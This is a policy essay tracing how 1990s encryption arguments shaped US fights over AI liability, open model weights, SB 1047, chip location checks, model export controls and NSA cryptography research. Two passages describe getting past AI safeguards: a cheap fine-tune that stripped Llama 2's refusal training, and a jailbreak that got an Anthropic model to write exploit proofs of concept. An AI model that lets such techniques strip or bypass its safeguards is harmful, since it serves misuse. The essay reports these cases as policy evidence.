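The alliance behind the letter resembled that of the 1990s, since the ACLU, EFF, CDT and CCIA had all fought the government's encryption policies. In its 2023 statement, CCIA gave its long record of defending Section 230 as a reason for joining the letter. This is more direct evidence that the earlier fights shaped this coalition than a similarity in arguments would be.

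Some old allies did not sign, including EPIC and all four of the main net neutrality groups. Google, Meta and OpenAI did not sign under their own names either, although trade associations can speak for companies that prefer not to be named.

The signatories objected mainly to the word "involves". In their example, a musician writes libellous lyrics and uses an AI tool to sing them. The musician is to blame, but the lawsuit would involve the provision of generative AI, so the maker of the tool would lose its immunity. They also noted that the bill defined generative AI as any system "capable of" producing novel content from a person's input. That might include predictive text, and it would include a general model that a website used only to sort posts for its moderators.

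Section 230 usually lets a court dismiss a weak claim early, before the expensive exchange of documents and testimony. The signatories argued that under the bill, a plaintiff could avoid early dismissal by plausibly alleging that AI had played some part, so website owners could face that expense even in cases they could win. They also worried about state laws. A Texas bill of March 2023 would have let people sue online services that helped residents find abortion pills. Section 230 would have blocked such a law, but the AI exception could have allowed suits against any service that used AI.

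These objections are strong where AI was involved in the post that caused the harm. The signatories overstated the bill's reach when they said it would make sites liable for "virtually all content". The exception applied only if the conduct behind a claim involved AI, and a libel that someone typed by hand on a site with an unrelated chatbot would not obviously qualify. Sponsors could have met much of the criticism by limiting the exception to material produced by the company's own model. Instead, Hawley asked the Senate to pass the text he had introduced in June.

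Most of the signatories' examples concern ordinary websites that use AI, and only a few concern companies like OpenAI. The groups were mainly protecting Section 230 from an exception they considered too broad. R Street defended AI itself more broadly in *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, warning that the bill "could stop the next digital revolution before it starts".

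After the defeat, Hawley kept to the same theme. *Hawley Urges Senate Leadership to Protect Americans and U.S. Elections*, from his office, quotes him warning against letting the companies that control social media use AI to tighten their hold on politics. At another AI hearing, he said of suing over manipulated images of oneself, "Most people don’t have money for that," according to his office's *Hawley Calls on Congress to Protect Americans’ Work Products & Images*. His remark shows a weakness in his own remedy, because opening the courts mainly helps people whose injuries are large enough to attract a lawyer or who can join a class action.

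Opponents of the companies kept citing Section 230 long after the bill had stalled. In February 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups marked Section 230's thirtieth anniversary by asking the Senate not to create a "new shield for Big Tech" by preempting state AI laws.

### Who shaped the senators' picture of AI

Leach (2026) argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that the technology industry strongly influenced how senators understood AI in all six hearings. She went through 15 hours of recorded testimony, marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes, and sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented.

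Her text says that ten of sixteen participants represented industry, but her own appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight of them are categorised only as "tech industry". The total rises to ten with Marcus and Bengio, whom she puts in both academia and industry, and to thirteen with Mitchell, Toner and Saunders, two of whom she describes as formerly in the industry. The industry's share is 38%, 48% or 62%, depending on the definition. It is a majority only if it includes people such as Saunders, who had come to criticise his former employer, so her abstract's claim that participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" is too strong.

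Leach finds three assumptions that industry witnesses made and senators accepted. One is that AI will bring enormous benefits. Altman said that OpenAI's systems could not yet help to cure cancer or fight climate change but might one day. Blumenthal later listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's qualification. This is her most convincing example, because the two statements can be compared directly.

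Another belief is that nobody can stop the technology. Dally said the "genie is already out of the bottle", Booker used the same image, and Blumenthal compared AI development to a gold rush and doubted that a pause would happen. Leach concludes that this belief kept Blumenthal from considering rules that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. But Blumenthal and Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a licence before developing the most advanced models. Marcus replied to Booker that some genies, including machines that improve themselves, were still in their bottles and that people might never want to release them.

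Leach calls the last assumption AI nationalism, the idea that American companies are building a technology that upholds the country's values and must stay ahead of rivals. Coons, for example, contrasted AI that strengthens open societies with AI that serves the Chinese Communist Party. Leach is less persuasive when she presents IBM's "precision regulation", which means regulating uses of AI instead of the technology itself, as part of a distinctly American approach. IBM's Montgomery told Coons at the same hearing that the EU's AI Act was "very consistent" with precision regulation.

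These problems come partly from the method. Leach coded the hearings alone, so nobody can tell whether a second reader would have marked the same passages. She began from theories about how powerful interests shape what people take for granted, which made her more likely to notice examples that fit. She also doesn't report how often each assumption appeared or was challenged. Her study is good evidence that the three assumptions were present and that senators repeated them, but weak evidence of how dominant they were or where the senators got them.

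She does point to one habit the industry brought from earlier hearings. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found that in more than fifteen hearings before the Senate Commerce Committee between 2015 and 2020, executives of information companies described privacy as a matter of users' control over their own data. That definition leaves companies free to collect whatever people do not refuse. When Ossoff asked Altman in May 2023 what a national privacy law should contain, Altman said privacy was far outside his expertise. When pressed, he said that people should at least be able to opt out of having their data used and to delete it easily.

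## Encryption arguments in disputes over open models, chips and AI research, 2024 to 2026

Senators drew their lessons for AI mostly from social media. Companies and campaigners arguing over who may have powerful AI models looked further back, to the encryption fight of the 1990s, which they had largely won. They had argued then that source code is speech, so officials cannot make people get a licence before publishing it. They had also argued that a back door for the police weakens everyone's security because criminals and foreign spies can find it too, that export controls on software fail because people abroad can copy it or write their own, and that a system outsiders can inspect is safer than a secret one.

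All four concerned encryption, which mostly protects people. An AI model may help a company find security holes in its own software, or help someone else break in. How well the old arguments apply to AI depends on which use is in question, and on whether copies of the model are on thousands of computers or one company runs it as a service.

### The comments to NTIA on open weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A developer that publishes them, as Meta did with its Llama models, lets anyone run the model on their own machines and modify it. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications, to study the risks and benefits of publishing weights. NTIA's request for comments drew 362 replies, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses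 to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Alan Davidson, the former CDT lawyer who had opposed the encryption export controls, headed NTIA at the time.

Several groups from that fight filed comments. CDT (2024) filed its own and drafted a joint letter with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The letter, published by the Open Source Initiative as *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024), defended the benefits of open models and asked officials to base any rules on marginal risk, meaning the risk that openness adds beyond what people can already do. For example, if a search engine already supplies a template for a fraudulent email, an open model that writes one adds little risk.

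The Open Technology Institute (2024), which had published the 2015 history of the Clipper fight, also filed. Kevin Bankston, who co-wrote that history, had by then moved to CDT to advise it on AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), part of the think tank ITIF, used the precedent most explicitly. It urged officials to learn from the encryption debates and leave open models alone, arguing that restrictions would slow innovation and weaken competition without reducing the risk.

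Caleb Withers of CNAS, a defence think tank, wrote that open-weight models bring only some of the benefits of open-source software and differ from it in important ways (Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*). One difference is that programmers can read open-source code line by line to find mistakes, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, so outsiders have to study the model by experiment.

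In July 2024, NTIA recommended watching open-weight models closely enough to act later, after also considering whether to restrict or promote them. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", and the agency's own summary, NTIA (2024), limits the advice to "currently available systems". NTIA explained that marginal risk is extremely difficult to measure, and Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA's admission that the report offers "relatively little insight" into future models.

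The Open Technology Institute welcomed the report. The groups got the policy they wanted, but NTIA based it on a shortage of evidence, which is weaker support than the principle that openness is safer. Davidson's career shows that the old alliance had a sympathetic listener in government, but not that he steered the result.

The argument for openness comes from cryptographers, who have held since the nineteenth century that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The usual example is the Clipper scheme, in which Matt Blaze, an outsider, found a flaw even though the government had kept the cipher secret. Open models offer some of the same advantages, since researchers can study them without the developer's permission and a hospital can run one without sending patients' records to anyone else.

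When someone finds a flaw in a cipher, its designers can replace it and users can switch to the new version. But a powerful model may be dangerous because it works well. If it can help design a pathogen, the developer has no patch to issue, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. Safeguards do not solve this. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 on computing to undo most of the training that made Meta's Llama 2 chat models refuse harmful requests.

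NTIA's plan to watch and respond works only for later releases. If officials learn from misuse that an open model is dangerous, they can restrict its successor, but the original stays in circulation.

Whether openness helps attackers or defenders more also depends on the subject. In software, both sides can use the same model to look for security flaws, and a defender who finds one can fix it for every customer within days. Defenders respond more slowly to a new disease, because even a fast vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. So someone can consistently favour open models for finding software bugs and oppose open release of a model that is expert in virology, but this position is hard to apply because one general-purpose model may do both.

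### California's SB 1047

State legislators acted without waiting for NTIA. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks on essential services that caused deaths or at least $500 million in damage. Legislators amended the bill substantially before passing it in August.

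| Part of the final bill | What it said | Opponents' objection | Supporters' reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train | Size is a poor measure of danger | Start-ups and universities would never reach it |
| Safety plan | Written plan before training; reasonable care to prevent critical harm; yearly outside audit | Nobody yet knows how to test for such harms | The largest companies had already promised similar tests |
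| Shutdown | Ability to shut down promptly every copy the developer controls | A "kill switch" would frighten off people who build on open models | Copies in other people's hands are exempt |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek penalties after harm or an imminent threat, up to 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% for later violations | Developers would answer for what strangers do with their models | Only developers that broke the law's duties would pay |

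The computation threshold was ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, and a model also had to meet the cost test. Responsibility for a modified version of a covered model passed from the original developer to whoever modified it only if they spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

That rule mattered most to Meta, which argued that the bill would deter companies from releasing open models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar case, as did Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. Google opposed the bill too. OpenAI objected mainly that Congress, not a state, should write such rules.

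Some of the bill's opponents had been in the encryption fight. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm, had earlier co-founded Netscape, which had to offer foreign users a weakened version of its browser because of encryption export controls. The trade association CCIA also opposed the bill, as did Zoe Lofgren, the Silicon Valley congresswoman who had defended internet companies since 1995. Lofgren complained that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. All three had consistent records, but each also had a current reason to object, because many of the affected companies were Andreessen's investments, CCIA's members or Lofgren's constituents.

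The supporters of California's SB 1047 were mostly newer to technology policy. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies on catastrophic risk, sponsored the bill, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it. Elon Musk said California should probably pass it. Anthropic criticised an early version. After Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, accepted many of the company's proposed changes, including a weaker role for the attorney general before any harm occurred, Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

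The two sides disagreed most over removable safeguards. Meta's allies thought it unfair to hold a company responsible when a stranger had stripped out its protections for $200. Supporters of the bill could answer that a careful company would foresee this, and that a developer has not taken reasonable care if it publishes a model capable of helping to kill thousands of people when anyone can remove the protections so cheaply. In practice, the bill would have allowed open release of large models until they became dangerous, and then made it very risky. Encryption companies never faced this choice, because a strong cipher can help a criminal hide a crime but does not supply the means to commit it.

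The "kill switch" objection was weaker. It had force against early drafts, but the final text covered only copies the developer controlled. Shutting down a service on one's own servers requires no hidden access to anyone else's computer, so the comparison with a back door fails.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a risky setting. He did not adopt the encryption arguments, and a supporter of tougher rules might also make his criticism of the threshold. Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, became law a year later without a shutdown duty.

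### Whether weights are speech

Neither NTIA nor Newsom had to decide whether the Constitution protects publishing model weights. Many people in the industry assume it does because of Bernstein's case, which an article in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, calls "a foundational case in the imaginations of Silicon Valley". The article disputes that assumption.

The judges in Bernstein protected source code because programmers write it for one another to read. Model weights are closer to object code, on which the judges gave no opinion, because an automated training process produces them and a person who opened the file would see only numbers. The paper describing how a developer trained the model, and the source code used to train it, are much closer to what Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish.

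Even if a court treated weights as speech, the government could still regulate what they do. In 2001 an appeals court in New York accepted that a program for breaking DVD copy protection was speech, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted the program's function. Under that approach, the government must show that a rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than it needs to. Preventing a biological attack would easily qualify as such an interest. A ban on all open models might restrict too much speech, while a ban on only those that had failed a specific weapons test would stand a better chance.

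Open models also let people write and research without a company watching, which supports the speech argument more strongly than the numbers that make up the weights do. A law against publishing weights would restrict users' speech as well as the developer's. Users could still turn to other models, but they would depend more on a few companies that decide what a model may discuss.

### Location checks on chips

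The back-door argument came up again over AI chips. The United States restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, but smugglers have moved them there through other countries. In May 2025 Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way to verify their location. In the House, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who trained as a physicist, promoted the same idea and also wanted to keep unlicensed chips from starting up.

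A location check of this kind can work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, about 12,000 kilometres from a server in Virginia, would need at least about 80 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer without extracting its key.

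Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, objected that August. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* recounts the failure of the Clipper chip and warns that built-in back doors and kill switches create "single points of failure". The company argued that phone features such as remote wiping are different because they are optional and the owner controls them. It published the post in English and Chinese. Chinese regulators had summoned its executives the week before over suspected tracking in the H20, a chip that the US had recently cleared for export, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

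Supporters replied that the Chip Security Act does not mandate kill switches or back doors. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill requires companies to verify where chips are and expressly rules out reading it as a demand for either feature. The group says it does not want those features either.

The bill's supporters had the stronger argument. Clipper gave the government a copy of every key, so a thief or a dishonest official could have listened to private calls. A location check needs no such copy and doesn't read anyone's messages or data. Someone who extracts a chip's signing key can lie about that chip's location, but this doesn't defeat the check on other chips or expose customers' work. The check does reduce privacy by revealing roughly where the owner's data centre is, but buyers of controlled chips already have to say where they will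 use them.

Nvidia's warning applies better to Foster's start-up lock. Any command that can disable a chip would be a target for theft, and an attacker who stole it could shut down hospitals and banks. The commercial objection to the Clipper chip applies to both proposals. Foreign buyers in the 1990s did not want telephones whose encryption keys the US government held, and Chinese buyers have a similar reason to prefer chips from Huawei, a Chinese rival.

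Nvidia can't have inherited this position, because its founders started the company in April 1993, the month the White House announced Clipper. It used a story its audience already knew, at a time when it wanted to keep selling to China. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data centres monitor their Nvidia chips, including their location. The software was consistent with Nvidia's distinction between features the customer controls and features the government requires, but it made it harder for the company to argue that locating a chip is dangerous in itself.

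### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Export controls on chips can work because chips are physical objects that have to be carried across borders. Encryption software was different because, by 1999, foreign companies were selling plenty of their own. Opponents of limits on AI often say that models will spread as encryption software did. The Commerce Department tested this claim on 12 June 2026, when it applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

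The order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world from using the models, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. American export law can treat giving a foreign national access to a controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which customers were foreign nationals, so it cut everyone off.

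The controls ended access to the models worldwide, which the 1990s controls could not do for encryption. Anthropic had never published the weights, and customers reached the models only through its servers, so the government only had to give orders to one company. The models became available again on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare described the wider arrangement between the government and the AI companies as a licensing system in practice.

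A disputed security finding prompted the order. Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's restrictions. People familiar with Amazon's concerns said the jailbreak let Fable write "proofs of concept", short programs that show a security hole is real, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Security teams write these programs to learn what to fix, and attackers can adapt them. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security firm and saw a copy of Amazon's findings, said the requests were for defensive work.

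Seventy-six security experts signed an open letter against the order, according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*. One was Jon Callas, a cryptographer who worked on the encryption program PGP in the 1990s and later for EFF. A rule about foreigners took a defensive tool away from Americans in June 2026, much as controls aimed at foreigners left Americans with weaker encryption in the 1990s.

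That is a good argument against sorting users by nationality, because nationality says little about whether somebody is a criminal. It doesn't show that controls on models must fail, since they can work while a model stays on its developer's servers and no rival has an equal. Once anyone publishes the weights of a comparable model, the situation is like that of encryption controls in 1999. Some experts put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the leading American ones.

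### The NSA and code-breaking research

The latest dispute returned to encryption itself, with the National Security Agency (NSA) again on one side. In July 2026 Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes two attacks that its researchers found using a Claude model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. The other improved on known attacks against a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic described both openly, as cryptographers normally do.

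On 3 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the request was some weeks old. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reports that Anthropic stopped in October, and OpenAI and Google in November, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, says it is unclear whether every company stopped. By 8 December the agency was disputing the reports, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*.

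In a joint answer on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They saw no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods, but they announced no pause. They endorsed the NSA's advice to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which rests on different mathematics, and promised to move their own systems by mid-2027.

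Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, took a different position from the NSA. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully, and that defenders may need time before the details are published. She opposes slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is common among cryptographers, who trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it.

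Reuters then reported that the NSA was considering going further. According to Wheatley's account of the story, researchers at private AI companies would need security clearances to continue their research, and the agency would see any code-breaking discovery first. Many of the companies' researchers are foreigners and could lose access to their own work. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," said Christopher Soghoian, a security expert who has worked for the ACLU and for Senator Ron Wyden. Daniel Castro of ITIF, whose Center for Data Innovation had invoked encryption in its comment to NTIA, also opposed restrictions. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), he argues that they could leave Americans more exposed because researchers would find fewer of the weaknesses that need fixing.

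The argument that code is speech is stronger for AI research than for model weights. The research produces proofs and papers that people read, and a clearance requirement would make researchers seek official permission before doing mathematics. A precedent older than Bernstein dates from 1981, when a panel of academics and officials recommended that cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Some did so for years. A voluntary request is hard to challenge in court, even though companies that depend on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse it.

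The American pause that the agency wants would not slow a Chinese laboratory working on the same problem, but it could stop that laboratory from stealing the answer. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear such theft. So the case for a pause rests mainly on how badly the companies guard their research, a problem that better security would address directly. The companies say they have already tightened theirs.

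Goldwasser's case also has a weak point, which is the time needed to replace broken cryptography. In August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies wrote of a "defenders' window" in which AI could help people repair old weaknesses before attackers exploited them, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). That works for ordinary software bugs, but replacing the cryptography in banks, telephones and government systems takes years. A spy who has recorded encrypted traffic can also read it once the cipher is broken, even if everyone has switched by then. A discovery can therefore help attackers long before it helps defenders. This supports her rule that researchers should delay publication, but for some discoveries the delay would have to be much longer than the few months security researchers usually allow.

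Secrecy also caused problems within days. Neither the companies nor the government named the affected standards. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes the rumours that followed, including fears that the encryption behind online banking had already collapsed. Organisations that wanted to protect themselves knew they should move to the new standards, but not which of their old systems to replace first.

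In the 1990s, software companies sided with civil liberties groups against the NSA. In 2026, by contrast, AI companies took their discoveries to the government first and consulted it on what to disclose, and the White House circulated their statement. The companies still resisted limits on their research. Soghoian, speaking from the civil liberties side, distrusted the NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. He told Reuters that with the NSA, "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots".

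## The attempt to block state AI laws, 2025

Most American AI law in 2025 came from the states, as most American privacy law had. In May, House Republicans tried to bar states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. They offered no federal rules in exchange, so their plan was a much harsher form of preemption than the national privacy bill that stalled in 2022.

### From a one-vote win to a 99 to 1 defeat

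House Republicans put the ban, which PolitiFact put at about 450 words, in the large tax and spending bill that President Trump wanted. It would have stopped states and cities from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the text reproduced by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that opposed the ban. Automated decision systems could include ordinary software that scores loan applicants or screens tenants. Lawyers at Goodwin, in *House Passes 10-Year Federal Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025), expected the ban to override existing laws in California, Colorado, New York, Illinois and Utah, along with more than 1,000 bills then before state legislatures.

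Before the House voted, Republicans exempted from the ban any state laws that impose criminal penalties, partly so that states could still prosecute people for sexual images of children. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to remove the whole ban, but the Rules Committee rejected her attempt, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The bill passed 215 to 214 on 22 May, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025). Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, wrote of the AI section on 3 June, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there."

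Senate Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets a budget bill pass by a simple majority but also lets senators strike out provisions that have little to do with the budget. Ted Cruz, who now chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on a grant. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* dates his committee's text to 5 June. The text offered states $500 million in new broadband money, and any state that took it would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years.

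The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to bring fast internet to places without it. BEAD already had $42.45 billion, and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a later version of Cruz's text put all of it at risk. According to her *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, NTIA, which runs BEAD, could cancel grants it had already made and reissue them with the AI conditions attached. A state might then have to give up its AI laws to keep funds it had already won. Cruz said the conditions covered only the new money, about 1.2% of the total.

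Marsha Blackburn also objected, because she feared that the ban would block Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which forbids using AI to copy a musician's voice without consent. Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill* notes that Nashville's music industry is important to her state. On the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a weaker, five-year version. It exempted some state laws, including those on children's safety, but only if they did not unduly or disproportionately burden AI systems.

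Blackburn abandoned the deal on 30 June. At about 4.30 the next morning the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). Blackburn sponsored the amendment with Cantwell, Edward Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican. Markey had written some of the first net neutrality bills, and Blackburn had fought them. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the wider budget bill, voted to keep it, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*.

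The tally exaggerates how unpopular the ban was, because the ban had already failed by the time senators voted to remove it. A vote taken before Blackburn changed her mind would probably have been much closer.

### Who opposed the ban

On 30 June, while the compromise was still on offer, more than 130 organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking them to drop the ban. The first four signatories listed were Common Sense Media (which campaigns on children's use of media), Encode AI, Young People's Alliance and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Roughly half of the signatories worked on children's safety online, sexual exploitation or trafficking. The table groups examples by the earlier fight in which they had been active.

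| Earlier fight | Signatories | What they stood to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trafficking and FOSTA | National Center on Sexual Exploitation, Shared Hope International, Rights4Girls | State laws on AI-made sexual images |
| Children's safety and KOSA | Common Sense Media, ParentsSOS, Issue One, Social Media Victims Law Center | State laws on chatbots and on product design for minors |
| Net neutrality | Demand Progress, National Hispanic Media Coalition, Future of Music Coalition | The states' freedom to act when federal regulators withdraw |
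| Privacy and consumer protection | Access Now, Center for Digital Democracy, Consumer Federation of America, Consumer Reports | Rules on automated decisions in state privacy laws |
| Antitrust campaigns against the platforms | American Economic Liberties Project, Open Markets Institute, Tech Oversight Project | Limits on software that sets rents |
| None: AI groups | Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Future of Life Institute, Center for AI and Digital Policy | State laws on the most capable models |
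| None: drawn in by the broadband money | Link Oregon, a public library in Pennsylvania | Grants for local networks |

None of the fourteen organisations that had defended Section 230 in the letter of December 2023 signed this one. Of the four main net neutrality groups, only Demand Progress did. Absence from a single letter is weak evidence of a group's position, since EPIC also did not sign but called the ban dangerous and thanked the senators who removed it. Still, the names show that the network that had campaigned for FOSTA and KOSA, often against the ACLU and EFF, did much of the organising.

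Few of the groups worked on AI safety, though two of those that did were among the four at the top. Encode, founded by students in 2020, had co-sponsored California's SB 1047. Brad Carson leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Future of Life Institute had campaigned on Europe's AI Act. The Center for AI and Digital Policy was new, but its founder, Marc Rotenberg, had opposed the Clipper chip at CPSR and then run EPIC for more than two decades.

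The signatories wrote about children, artists and consumers, and did not mention catastrophic risk. AI safety groups could protect laws on dangerous models by joining a campaign about other harms, because the ban threatened both kinds of law. This made the campaign broad but fragile. If Cruz had offered exemptions that the children's groups trusted, many of those groups would have had less reason to sign, while the AI safety groups would have gained nothing.

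In July many of the same organisations, now joined by Fairplay and the Open Technology Institute, wrote to congressional leaders again to oppose any revival of the ban. This time they set out what they meant by AI safety. They asked for testing before and after a model's release and protection for whistleblowers, which AI safety groups had long wanted. They also asked for explanations and human review of important automated decisions, which the GDPR and Colorado's 2024 law provide.

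State officials had their own laws to protect. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the ban's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states. When Republican leaders in Congress considered attaching a new ban to the annual defence bill that November, 36 attorneys general signed a letter against it, including Republicans from Idaho, South Carolina, Tennessee and Utah. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, which sent the letter, most of the twenty states with general privacy laws let people opt out of high-risk automated decisions. A ban would therefore have cut into privacy laws that the states had spent seven years writing.

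Attorneys general had also learned from suing social media companies. On 14 October 2026, eight of them filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, sees the method as taken directly from the social media cases.

### What each side learned from the internet

Cruz suggested the ban at a hearing in May 2025, where he praised the light rules that Congress and the Clinton administration had chosen for the early internet. The closest precedent was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, written by Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who had also written Section 230. It barred states from imposing new taxes on internet access for three years. In 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, one of the groups that defended Section 230 in 2023, had proposed a similar "learning period" for AI and cited the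 tax law as a model.

The precedent supports a much narrower measure than the one Cruz wanted. In 1998 Congress barred states from collecting certain taxes for three years, but states could still regulate how internet companies treated their customers. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016. Opponents of the Cruz-Blackburn deal warned that temporary federal bans tend to last, so the cut from ten years to five did little to reassure them.

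The supporters' better argument was that complying with many different state laws would be expensive. According to Rep. Gabe Evans's office, he and Rep. Nick Langworthy, both Republicans, later told the Commerce Department that states had enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, almost 50% more than the year before. A start-up that sells hiring software in thirty states could face different definitions, notices and audits in each, and research on GDPR suggests that such costs are hardest on small firms. Supporters also argued that the burden would help China, which would be true only if state laws slowed American companies down.

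But the number of state laws is a poor measure of what they cost AI developers. The attorneys general listed laws against deceiving voters with AI, making spam calls and using software to fix rents, and most AI developers can comply with these laws without changing their models. The strongest pressure for the ban also came from large companies. It was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it as too blunt.

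Opponents drew a different lesson from the same decades. In 2012 Washington State made it a crime to publish advertisements for trafficked children, and Backpage persuaded a federal judge to block the law, partly because of Section 230. Congress took six more years to pass FOSTA. It had also debated privacy and children's safety for years without passing a general law. Blackburn, who had sponsored KOSA, told the Senate that "this body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology" (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*).

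Her argument works well against a ban on state laws with no federal law to replace them, but it is weaker against preemption in general, because a federal law as strict as the state laws it replaced would address most of her objections. In 2025 nobody had proposed such a law.

### What the courts decided about net neutrality

The net neutrality fight had produced a legal rule that Congress can override state law by passing a statute, but a federal agency can do so only with power Congress has given it.

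When the FCC repealed its net neutrality rules in 2017, it classified broadband as an information service, which left it with almost no authority over broadband companies. The same order barred states from writing their own net neutrality rules. Mozilla sued, along with Public Knowledge, Free Press and more than twenty state attorneys general. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but struck down the blanket ban on state rules by two votes to one. The majority held that the FCC could not stop states from regulating broadband when it lacked the authority to regulate broadband itself.

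California had passed its own net neutrality law in 2018, sponsored by Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047. Broadband trade associations sued to block the law, arguing that it conflicted with the federal policy of leaving broadband alone. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit refused, reasoning that the FCC's decision to give up its authority over broadband did not create a federal rule that a state law could conflict with. The FCC tried to take the authority back in 2024, but another appeals court ruled in January 2025 that broadband is an information service under the statute itself.

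These rulings matter a great deal when a president tries to block state AI laws without Congress. They would not have helped the states if the Cruz ban had passed, because Congress would have enacted it.

### The executive order of December 2025

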